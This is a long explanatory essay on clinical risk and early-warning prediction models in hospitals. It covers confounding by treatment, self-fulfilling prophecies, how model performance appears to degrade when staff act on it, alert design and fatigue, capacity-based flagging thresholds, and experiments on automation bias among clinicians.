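The best-known warning comes from *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality* (1997), in which Cooper and colleagues compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. The hope was that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced rules that a person could read, and according to one of them, asthma lowered the risk of death.

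Doctors knew it would be absurd to send patients with pneumonia home because they also had asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients with pneumonia. The researchers on the original project had also trained a neural network, which was more accurate than the simpler models, but nobody could read it to see whether it contained the same pattern or others like it, so they chose a logistic regression for use with patients.

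Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of patients with asthma die when they all go to intensive care, 25% would die at home, and 10% of other patients die under usual care. A model fitted to the records predicts a 5% risk of death for asthma patients, which is correct for the care they had. In the mixture formula q is 1, so the records contain no information about the 25%. A hospital that used the 5% to send these patients home would raise their death rate to 25% by withdrawing the intensive care that had kept it low.

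Caruana and colleagues found the asthma effect again with a newer kind of model, which adds up separate curves that an expert can inspect and edit. Deleting the asthma term helps, but in the invented example it only raises the patients' predicted risk from 5% to about 10%, still far below 25%. The expert also has to notice the problem first, which is easy with asthma but might not be with an obscure blood test.

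### When a pessimistic score proves itself right

Once a hospital uses a score, the score itself starts to change who gets treated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work through a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with the better outlook, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. With 100 patients of each kind and invented survival figures, the result could look like this:

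| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, total | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| AUROC for survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, yet the model's AUROC goes up because the policy has widened the gap between the groups. A committee that checked only the AUROC would think the policy had succeeded.

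A calibration check would flag a problem here, since the model predicted 40% survival for the fast-growing group and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it can't have improved any treatment decision. Either the model changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only for people whom the treatment doesn't affect.

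If the cancer centre retrains the model on the new data, the predicted survival for patients with fast-growing tumours becomes 20%, the calibration looks fine again, and the case for withholding treatment looks stronger. Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar invented case in which a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a predicted survival of 9%, is refused ECMO and dies. After some years, the retrained model predicts 0% survival for such patients. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer gives these patients ECMO.

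This loss of learning can happen even when no patient is worse off. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a patient would have died even on ECMO, withholding it didn't change the outcome, but the death seems to confirm the forecast whether or not ECMO would have saved them. As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whose doctors treated them despite a bad forecast. This leaves less data to learn from and requires a record of which decisions the forecast influenced.

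All of this is theory so far. The proofs cover a model with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1 even without extreme treatment effects. No one knows how often this happens in hospitals, though the researchers point to prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

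### When a useful score looks wrong

By contrast, a high early warning score normally brings more care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, the AUROC must fall if the extra care helps everyone who gets it.

In the invented ward of 1,000 patients, the score flags 125, of whom 30 deteriorate. Suppose staff respond to every flag and their response prevents some of those 30 deteriorations.

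| | No response | Response prevents half | Response prevents four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 23% |
| AUROC, from the flag alone | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The score appears worse when staff respond to it well. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) generalise this in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, arguing that the more a model and the response to it improve outcomes, the faster the model seems to degrade. A hospital that switched the score off because of the figures in the right-hand column would no longer prevent 24 deteriorations.

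Van Amsterdam and colleagues think this possibility changes how to interpret poor results such as the Michigan team's for Epic's first sepsis model. They offer no evidence, however, that staff acted on the scores and prevented a good deal of sepsis, which would have to be true for this to explain the Michigan result.

Refitting the model can make matters worse. Suppose the hospital refits it on data from the year in which staff prevented half of the deteriorations. The model now gives patients similar to the 125 a predicted risk of 12%. If the hospital's threshold for flagging patients is 15%, it stops flagging them, staff stop responding, and 30 of them deteriorate the next year. Lenert and colleagues therefore warn that refitting may not be the best response to a model that seems to be failing.

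Vaid and colleagues (2023) used simulations based on 130,000 intensive care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston to estimate the size of the effect. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining on data that its own use had altered. In another scenario, a model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was built after the hospital had started using a model for kidney injury. When both ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that the models interfere because preventing one complication can also prevent a death that would have followed from it. The new model then learns from patients whom the old one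 has already helped. These simulated losses depend on how often the simulated doctors act on the model's predictions and how well their treatments work.

Vaid wants hospitals to keep track of which patients a prediction affected. Without that record, a hospital whose positive predictive value has dropped from 24% to 12% can't easily tell whether the model is succeeding or failing, because a change in the patients or laboratory equipment could cause the same drop. Comparing outcomes before and after launch gives weak evidence, because other things change at the same time. Balcarcel and van Amsterdam, with their colleagues, both recommend randomly assigning units or clinicians to have the model or not and comparing their patients' outcomes, as the CONCERN trial did. By contrast, the US and European medicines agencies' guidance on monitoring centres on predictive performance, according to van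 Amsterdam and colleagues.

### Models that estimate the effect of treatment

An alternative is to predict the patient's risk separately under each treatment plan, which researchers call prediction under intervention. For the woman with pneumonia, the model might estimate a risk of 12% on the ward and 7% in intensive care, and the doctor could weigh the five-point difference against the harms of moving her. A related type of model estimates the difference directly.

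Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. A randomized trial gets round this by letting chance decide who is treated, but the trial must be large and have detailed records to distinguish patients like A from patients like B. Ordinary hospital records are far more plentiful, but they need a correction because chance did not decide who was treated. One correction is inverse probability weighting. If nine in ten patients like the woman went to intensive care and one in ten stayed on the ward, the analysis counts each patient who stayed ten times, to represent the whole group.

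This method works only if the record contains every reason for the doctors' choice that also bears on the outcome. If doctors kept some patients on the ward because they looked well, and nobody charted that, the ward will seem safer than it is. The method would not work at all on the original asthma data if every patient with asthma had gone to intensive care, because there would be no asthma patients on the ward to compare them with.

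Checking when each entry reached the record will not fix this. Yang and colleagues treat it as a causal problem, separate from data leakage, and say that claims about an action's effect need a causal or comparative study. An effect model is also harder to test than a risk score. It predicts a patient's outcome both with and without the action, but only one of those outcomes can be observed and compared with the prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues, who favour these models, acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold from one hospital to another and that their effect on care at scale still needs research.

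### Recommending treatments on the ward

Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) made a more direct attempt in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, where they aimed to build a tool that would show staff which treatment a flagged patient needs. Doctors reviewed the charts of 3,995 hospital stays from four US health systems, all of ward patients with an eCART score in the top 5%. They judged that 2,480 of these stays involved a real deterioration, and listed the treatments that would have been lifesaving in each. The researchers trained models on three of the health systems to predict the ten most common treatments, and tested them on 622 stays at the fourth.

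Most AUROCs fell between 0.7 and 0.9. Drugs for abnormal heart rhythms were the easiest to predict, with an average AUROC of 0.87 across the models, and blood thinners were the hardest, at 0.66. Many patients hadn't yet received the treatment when their score rose, so a prompt might have got it to them sooner.

These models predict whether a reviewer would call a treatment lifesaving, not how much the treatment would change the outcome. The reviewers could read notes from after the event, including how the patient responded. If a patient got fluids and recovered, a reviewer could wrongly credit the fluids when the patient would have recovered anyway. Expert review is still better than copying whatever doctors did at the time. But a model trained this way could recommend antibiotics for both A and B without indicating that they would help one of them ten times as much.

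The researchers left current treatments out of the inputs so that the models wouldn't imitate existing practice. A model could therefore suggest antibiotics for the woman with pneumonia, who has presumably been taking them for three days. The training and test data also contained only real deteriorations, but on a live ward the tool would have to deal with false alarms too. These made up 38% of the charts the doctors reviewed and included patients whose heart rate had jumped because they got out of bed. Pulick and colleagues measured how well the models agreed with reviewers on past cases, so whether patients would do better with the recommendations has not been tested.

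### When risk is a good enough guide

A ward doctor could fairly reply that nobody gives ECMO because of a red marker. The marker prompts someone to look at the patient, and a risk estimate may be all the hospital needs for that. Much of the value of a visit is in finding out whether anything can be done, and there is more to find in sicker patients. A visit also takes little enough effort that its threshold was only 5%, and an error of several points in the estimated benefit wouldn't change the decision for most flagged patients.

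Balcarcel and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say that causal methods may be unnecessary for a model that only estimates the probability of an event. But they add that feedback can arise once the estimate influences treatment, even indirectly, and especially when the outcome comes long after the prediction. A 5 a.m. visit prompted by a prediction about the next few hours carries less of this risk. A programme that phones the patients most likely to be readmitted within a month carries more, and needs better evidence that the calls help those patients.

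Patients A and B would both get a visit under a 5% threshold, so it wouldn't matter that the score ranks A above B, who would benefit more. The ranking matters if the night doctor has time for only one of them, because a list sorted by risk puts A first. A's doctors may have known since the afternoon that he was dying and agreed with him to focus on his comfort, while B's fever may have started at midnight.

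## How scores direct attention to some patients and away from others

However the list is sorted, the night doctor can't spend the same twenty minutes with both A and B. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Herbert Simon (1971) argued more generally that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In the passage that Healthcare Economist quotes, he concludes that people need to allocate their attention efficiently among the sources competing for it.

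A risk score that updates every 15 minutes produces nearly 2,000 numbers a day on a ward of 20 patients, but the ward has no more nurses than before. Any benefit from the score comes from changing which patients the nurses see first, or see at all. The size of that change depends on how the hospital displays the score.

### Four ways to show a score

A score is easiest to ignore when it appears only as a number in a column. If the score of the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia rises from 28 at 10 p.m. to 47 at 2 a.m., the night doctor notices the rise only if he opens the patient list, reads down the column and remembers the earlier score. If he is busy on another ward, nothing happens, and nobody can tell afterwards that he missed it.

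A list sorted by risk score ranks patients for the clinician. A patient with a score of 47 might be first on a quiet night and tenth on a bad one, even though her condition is the same. Somebody still has to open the list regularly and decide how far down to read. Some hospitals give that job to one person. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals to put every patient above a threshold on an electronic watch list. The list would be monitored by a physician assistant, who covers about 200 patients per shift and can check on only some of them.

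An interruptive alert goes to whoever has the chart open or is carrying the phone, and that person has to stop and respond. At five o'clock the woman's alert may interrupt the doctor halfway through writing a prescription for another patient. The recipient may also have to pass the alert on. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of warning tools, includes a randomized trial with 19,116 patients in which the alerts went to a nurse manager. Flagged patients in the alert group did no better than those in the control group.

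When an alert pages a separate team, the ward staff no longer decide whether to check the patient, and someone from outside the ward has to come to the bedside. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* reports on an automated system on two wards of a British hospital. Its percentages imply roughly 400 notifications to the rapid response team among 2,139 patients in the control period and roughly 500 among 2,263 patients once the system was running, or about one for every four or five patients.

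### One model, two displays

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, measured how much the display format matters. Their model uses diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic details to estimate a patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. They ran it when patients checked in at three neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The clinics didn't screen everyone for suicide risk, although some of the conditions they treat, such as Huntington's disease, increase that risk.

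Over six months from August 2022, the model put 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) at a risk of 2% or more. The software randomly assigned each of those visits to one of two displays. In the passive version, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a summary panel of the chart. In the interruptive version, the clinician also got a pop-up window. Clinicians could see the same window by hovering over the passive notice, so the two versions differed only in whether they interrupted the clinician.

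| | Pop-up | Passive notice |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician's notes record an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's announcement, *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025), describes the 42% as risk assessments that doctors conducted. But the trial counted choices made in the window, and for nearly half of them the notes contain no assessment. Some clinicians may have asked the patient without recording it, and others may have clicked and moved on. The comparison of 22% with 4% is more reliable and still shows a sixfold difference.

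A year earlier, when there was no display, clinicians at the same clinics documented an assessment in 64 of 832 visits (8%) by patients at similar predicted risk. The passive notice therefore appears no better than no display, and possibly worse. But the earlier year wasn't part of the random assignment, and the clinics' habits may have changed in between, so the comparison does not establish that the notice discouraged anyone from asking.

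The trial did not show whether the extra attention helped anyone. Walsh and colleagues found no record of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or psychiatric admissions in either group within 30 days, and the trial was too small to detect an effect on attempts. The absence of recorded attempts is still surprising, because the predicted risks averaged a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Either the model badly overestimated the risk in these clinics, or the hospital's records missed attempts that other hospitals treated. If the model overestimated the risk, most of the pop-ups prompted neurologists to ask a painful question of people who were in no particular danger.

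The trial also placed very little burden on clinicians, since 289 pop-ups among 71 clinicians over six months come to about four each. AJMC (2025) quotes Walsh as saying that health systems have to balance how well such alerts work against their downsides. A nurse on a busy ward could get four in one shift, and the trial does not show that she would still respond at the rate the neurologists did.

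### How many patients staff review for each case

Clinicians who get many alerts, most of them false, tend to start dismissing them unread, a problem known as alert fatigue. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, list it among the reasons prompts in the record often achieve less than their designers hoped, and suggest that passive displays may cause less of it. Walsh and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians preferred passive displays but admitted that they might overlook them.

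The number of alerts staff get for each real case depends on the threshold. In the invented ward of 1,000 patients, 50 deteriorate, and the hospital's threshold has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. The comparison below includes a lower threshold with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%. The hours are based on a twenty-minute visit to every flagged patient.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
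|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 125 | 278 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 30 | 40 |
| Patients reviewed per case | about 4 | about 7 |
| Doctor's hours | 42 | 93 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 875 | 10 of 722 |

The average number of visits per case found rises only from 4 to 7, but finding the last ten cases takes 153 more visits, about 15 for each. By the reasoning that set the threshold for a bedside visit at 5%, or one useful visit in 20, even these visits are worth making. But they take 51 more hours, and the threshold formula doesn't account for where the doctor will find that time.

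Measured workloads can be higher than those in either column. With Epic's second sepsis model, staff at four health systems would have had to review at least 21 high scores for every one that was soon followed by sepsis, although this figure counts scores rather than patients.

Alert fatigue can cancel out the gain from a lower threshold. For example, if staff respond to 80% of flags at the higher threshold, they reach 24 of the 30 flagged patients who deteriorate. The lower threshold flags 40 such patients, but if the extra alerts reduce the response rate to 50%, staff reach only 20. The lower threshold helps them reach more patients only if the response rate stays above 60%. These response rates are invented. The Vanderbilt trial can't show how real rates would change, because it used a single threshold and had a light alert load.

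Some correct alerts also aren't worth the interruption. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* points out that a score such as NEWS must add to what is already clinically evident, or it may only distract from clinical judgment. The alert about the woman with pneumonia is an example, since the night doctor already knew about her. If staff already knew about half of the 30 cases flagged at the higher threshold, they would review about 8 patients, not 4, for each case they didn't already know about.

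### Flagging as many patients as staff can see

Most of the thresholds described so far came from the accuracy of the score or from the value of a visit. Chan and colleagues start instead from the number of people that staff can serve. In their example, 100 people might need some service, and each person's chance of needing it lies somewhere between 0 and 1, spread evenly. The algorithm ranks them perfectly. Someone without a flag has a 10% chance of requesting the service anyway, and a flag raises that to 60%. If f is the share of people flagged, the expected number of requests is

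100 × (0.1 + 0.5f)

When requests outnumber places, the places go to requesters at random. The table shows how many people who need the service would get it with 10 places and with 40.

| Share flagged | Requests | Average chance that a requester needs the service | People in need served, 10 places | People in need served, 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
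| 30% | 25 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 17.8 |
| 40% | 30 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 21.0 |
| 60% | 40 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 26.0 |
| 100% | 60 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

If a service has 40 places, flagging 40% of people leaves ten places empty. Flagging 60% fills them all, and flagging more only adds requests from people who are less likely to need the service.

With 10 places, it is best to flag 30% of people. Ten people would ask for a place even without flags, so the places always fill, but those ten are a random draw and only half of them would need the service. Flags bring in people at higher risk, who take most of the places. Past 30%, the additional people flagged are less likely to need a place and begin to crowd out those who do, an effect that Chan and colleagues call cannibalization. Their general rule is to calculate two shares, the one that just fills the places and the one that makes the average requester most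 likely to need the service, and to flag whichever is larger.

In this example, leaving staff idle is the more serious of the two mistakes. A hospital that always flagged 40% would lose 5 of a possible 26 cases when it had 40 places, but only 0.1 of a case when it had 10.

Two of the assumptions fit a hospital ward badly. One is that people who ask for help without a flag are no more likely than average to need it. A nurse who phones the doctor at two in the morning has usually noticed a problem. Chan and colleagues tried a version in which higher-risk groups are also more likely to come forward without a flag, and the best policy then flags fewer people. The other assumption is that places are given out at random. If staff always serve the requesters with the highest scores first, flagging too many people does much less harm. It can even be best to flag everyone, in which case the hospital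 is in effect working from a list sorted by score instead of using flags to select patients.

### A simulated sepsis service

Chan and colleagues used records from 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals to simulate how much this might matter in practice. Each run drew 200 patients, about as many as one physician assistant covers, and limited the assistant to between 10 and 100 checks in an eight-hour shift. A flagged patient had a 60% chance of being checked if the assistant had not reached the limit, and any other patient had a 10% chance. The researchers chose these rates with a clinician at the hospital rather than by measuring what staff did. They counted how many of the patients who developed sepsis within the next eight hours were checked.

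Thresholds that always flagged the top 20% or the top 40% of patients missed up to 40% of the cases that the best threshold for the hospital's staffing level would have reached. To make up a 40% loss by hiring, the hospital would need about two-thirds more staff time.

The simulation also compared Epic's second sepsis model, which had an AUROC of 0.826, with a model that the researchers trained themselves, which had an AUROC of 0.806. Both were built from gradient-boosted trees. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model led to 13% more checks on patients with sepsis on average, and 22.8% more at most, despite its lower AUROC.

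This is because the AUROC also reflects performance at thresholds that such a small service would never use. When the service had few places, the best policy was to flag about 5% of patients with the researchers' model or 8% with Epic's, which is about 9 or 16 of the 200. At the thresholds that mattered when staff were scarce, the researchers' model identified more of the sepsis cases, and its weaker performance at other thresholds made no difference.

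The researchers trained the model on local records and say that it isn't a clinical recommendation, so these results are not a reason to prefer it over others. They also kept the response rate fixed at 60% however many patients the software flagged, which leaves out alert fatigue. A real assistant might respond less often as flags increase, and that would be a reason to flag fewer patients than the simulation suggests. A hospital could still use the approach, but it would first have to measure how many patients its staff can see in a shift and how often they respond with and without a flag.

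### The patients without a flag

At the higher threshold, the lack of a flag lowers a patient's estimated risk on the invented ward from 5% to 2.3%. Staff who attended only to flagged patients would miss 20 of the 50 deteriorations.

More realistically, staff may see unflagged patients a little later or a little less often. Suppose 50 patients deteriorate, and the score would flag 30 of them. Without the score, staff recognize half of the deteriorations in time, 15 in the group it would flag and 10 among the rest. With the score, they recognize 24 in the flagged group but only 8 among the rest, because they have less time for unflagged patients. The total rises from 25 to 32, but staff miss two patients they would otherwise have caught.

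An evaluation that follows only flagged patients would count the nine people who gained and miss the two who lost. As *Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarizes it, the trial that sent alerts to a nurse manager compared only flagged patients. The CONCERN trial did better because it counted deaths among both flagged and unflagged patients. Its lower death rate therefore includes any extra deaths among patients with green icons, although it doesn't show whether there were any.

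There is little evidence that alerts draw care away from unflagged patients. None of the studies discussed here measured this effect directly, and the available evidence concerns emergencies rather than risk scores.

The closest evidence comes from a University of Chicago study of what happens to the other patients on a ward after one of them has a cardiac arrest or moves to intensive care. Over the next six hours, the odds that another patient on the ward would have a similar crisis rose by about 18%, according to UChicago Medicine's *The neighborhood effect*, which attributes the rise to distraction. Across the study's 83,723 admissions, RT Magazine reports 3.6 crises per 1,000 six-hour periods of patient care when the previous six hours had no crisis, 5.0 after one crisis and 7.1 after more than one.

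Adjusting for other differences removed more than half of the gap between 3.6 and 5.0, leaving an increase of 0.6 per 1,000 after a single crisis. On a ward with 19 other patients, that would be one additional crisis for about every 90 crises. Distraction may not explain all of this increase, since wards differ from day to day in ways that records don't capture. If distraction had delayed care, one might also expect the next patient to be sicker on reaching intensive care, but The Hospitalist reports no difference in severity at transfer or in overall mortality.

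Rapid response calls provide further evidence, because the team that comes to the bedside often has patients of its own. In *Early warning scores and critical care transfer*, Nestor, Donnelly and colleagues (2021) raise the concern that a team led by intensive care doctors might divert resources from its existing patients. In *Incidents resulting from staff leaving normal duties to attend medical emergency team calls*, the Concord Medical Emergency Team Incidents Study Investigators (2014) tried to count the consequences at a 650-bed teaching hospital in Sydney. After reports of problems such as late medicines, they completed 1,490 interviews with staff who had left their normal duties to attend such calls. Summarising the study in *Emergency callout frustrations*, Colyer (2014) reports that the calls significantly disrupted team members' routines but caused no major harm to patients. However,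 staff who had been away may not have known about every consequence.

The way a hospital organizes its response also seems to matter. *Outcomes following changing from a two-tiered to a three-tiered hospital rapid response* used the same interview method at an Australian teaching hospital after it added a third level to its response system. The rate of incidents caused by staff leaving other duties fell by about a quarter. The study relied on staff reports, and because it compared periods before and after the change, other changes at the hospital could explain some of the fall.

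An emergency call takes several people away from their patients at once. A red marker might take one doctor away for twenty minutes, but there are many more red markers. On the invented ward, visits to the 95 patients flagged in error would take about 32 hours of a doctor's time. To know how those visits affected other patients, the hospital would have to find out who else needed the doctor during those hours.

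## Following, ignoring and checking a score

Clinicians who look at a score may accept it when it is wrong, dismiss it when it is right, or take a low score to mean that the patient is safe. Training that reduces one of these errors can increase another, because staff who learn to take every alert seriously will also act on more false alerts, while those who learn to be sceptical will dismiss more correct ones.

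### How the errors happen at the bedside

In a hypothetical case, a man of 80 is breathless and the sepsis model flags him. His ankles are swollen, he has no fever, and he has gained four kilos in a week, all of which suggests heart failure. The doctor treats him for sepsis anyway and gives him a litre of fluid through a drip, which makes his breathing worse.

On another night, the score correctly flags a 66-year-old woman, but the doctor has already answered five alerts since midnight and found nothing each time. He closes the sixth without opening her chart, and by noon she is in intensive care. His impatience is understandable. On the invented ward where 24% of flagged patients deteriorate, a doctor's first five flags will all be false alarms about a quarter of the time (0.76⁵), even though the score is working as measured.

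The third patient, a 45-year-old who had bowel surgery two days ago, has no flag. His nurse notices that his belly is harder and more painful than it was, but his vital signs are nearly normal and his score is 22, so she decides to wait for the morning round. On the invented ward, 2.3% of unflagged patients deteriorate. If a change like this is three times as common among patients who deteriorate as among those who don't, and the score doesn't already reflect it, his risk is about 6.6%. That is above the 5% threshold for a worthwhile bedside visit.

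Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, when other available information contradicts it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a bad recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no prompt. The doctor who gave the fluid made an error of commission, and the nurse who waited made an error of omission. The doctor who closed the sixth alert made the opposite mistake, giving the machine too little weight.

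Anchoring can look like automation bias from the outside. People who see a number before they make an estimate tend to stay too close to it, wherever it came from. A doctor is anchoring if a computer's 12% lowers his estimate only as much as a colleague's guess of 12% would, and showing automation bias if he gives the figure extra weight because a computer produced it. Anchoring can also make people dismiss a score. A doctor who decided at 2 a.m. that a patient was fine may hardly change his mind when her score jumps at 5 a.m.

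### Experiments with right and wrong predictions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how far clinicians will follow a bad prediction. The models were diagnostic and did not produce risk scores; they estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's acute respiratory failure. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged written cases with test results and chest X-rays. Each saw two cases without a prediction and six with one, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*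 (Malcom and Smith).

Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Without a prediction, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which gave alert readers a reason to distrust the prediction. Few seem to have acted on it, and the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). On these averages, the standard model's benefit would disappear if about one prediction in five were biased, or one in three with heatmaps.

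*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. This experiment also concerned diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

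| Radiologist's experience | Ratings correct, suggestion right | Ratings correct, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The percentages may not apply in a hospital, because the tool was simulated and the researchers chose how often it failed.

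*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging*, a small experiment from October 2026, also found that training helps. Twenty radiology residents judged written cases alongside breast cancer risk estimates from a language model, and those with more training were much less likely to show automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). With so few residents, the true size of that difference is very uncertain.

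*The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of a conventional risk prediction. The researchers gave 51 US oncologists three cases of advanced lung cancer. For each case, the oncologists estimated the patient's life expectancy and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and discuss plans for future care. They then saw one sentence from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again. The sentence gave expected survival as a range of months, compared the patient with the doctor's other patients, or did both. The researchers randomly varied which format came with each case.

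An oncologist's estimate counted as accurate if it was within 33% of a figure derived from a published prognostic index. Overall, accuracy rose from 54.9% to about 76%. It rose by only 2 points, which could be chance, when the oncologists saw just a comparison with their whole panel of patients ("a poor prognosis"). It rose by 27 points when they saw a range of months and by 33 when they saw both. This matters for early warning scores that are really ranks, because a doctor can't tell from a rank alone how high the risk is.

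The algorithm's range was always centred on the figure that the researchers used to mark the answers. Anyone who copied it would have been marked accurate, so the study can't show whether the oncologists would have noticed a bad prediction. It does show that they were willing to change their estimates, even though anchoring on their first estimates should have held them back.

The oncologists' decisions hardly changed. Recommendations for palliative care and for planning discussions each rose by about one percentage point. Guidelines already support both for advanced cancer, so many of the oncologists may have thought them right whether the patient had 8 months to live or 20. Under the threshold formula, a more accurate p does not change the decision if it stays on the same side of the threshold. The choice of participants may also have affected the result, since 27 of the 51 were professional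 contacts of the lead investigator.

None of these experiments tested a live deterioration score with ward staff, and in each one clinicians were asked to read a prediction that a busy doctor might have skipped. Wider research has found clinicians relying on AI both too much and too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found that ten reported over-reliance or related biases, while others described clinicians dismissing alerts or losing trust sharply after seeing an error, even when the system was performing as expected. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis not limited to medicine, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

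### What clinicians say about scores

Clinicians may not mention a score unless someone asks about it. In *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact*, Payne and colleagues (2024) showed twelve clinicians cases resembling sepsis in a simulated health record, with patient data, notes and an early warning score. In their first analysis, the clinicians used the clinical data and did not mention the score. After the interviewers asked about it, they discussed it in later cases too.

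Ignoring the score in that setting may have been reasonable. The clinicians had time to read the whole chart, and the score may have added nothing new. But they also said they didn't know how to interpret or apply it, and wanted to know how its makers had derived and validated it. Payne and colleagues sum up their attitude as "Trust but Verify". The clinicians thought the score would be most useful in a list of many patients, where nobody has read every chart, though they also complained of too much noise for the signal.

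*Be Really Careful about That* (Butler, Doubleday and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven physicians and eight nurses reacted to prototype displays built around eCART scores. They too liked using scores to decide whom to see first. One physician said he would probably pass over a high score that was falling and look at the ones that were rising. A nurse warned that long-standing conditions can inflate a score, so the team still has to look up the patient's background. Another physician would use the score to find patients he didn't know about, but not to check whether his treatment was working, because he doubted that the model accounted for what he had done.

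The prototypes also showed separate scores for different organ systems, and one physician worried that people would choose a specialist based on which score was high. A surgeon who saw a high cardiovascular score might call cardiology, and one who saw a high sepsis score might call the infectious disease team, before either had worked out what was wrong.

Two sepsis tools in Pennsylvania had problems that a better display would not have solved. *Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025) describes them, drawing on reports by Guidi and Ginestra and their colleagues. The first tool detected patients who already had signs of sepsis, and clinicians found it largely redundant because they were already monitoring or treating most of those patients. The team then built a tool to predict sepsis before it was obvious. Clinicians liked it less, and it led to fewer changes in care. Many patients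 were stable when the alert arrived, and the hospital had no standard list of next steps.

Staff may already know a patient is ill if an alert comes after the illness is visible, and they may have nothing to treat if it comes earlier. The developers suggested aiming future tools at patients whom clinicians tend to overlook and who would benefit most from early treatment. This group is narrower than everyone at high risk, and finding it requires evidence about who benefits from treatment, which a risk score doesn't contain.

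### What a user can check

Advising clinicians to verify a score helps only if they have something they can check. The inputs are the easiest thing to check at the bedside. A nurse can repeat a blood pressure, or notice that a reading is five hours old or that a patient's pulse was 130 because he had just climbed back into bed. She may also know what information is missing. A physician told Butler and colleagues about a patient who was sent home with a charted oxygen saturation of 100% because the discharging doctor didn't know he was on extra oxygen. A model that included the saturation but not the oxygen supply would make a similar mistake.

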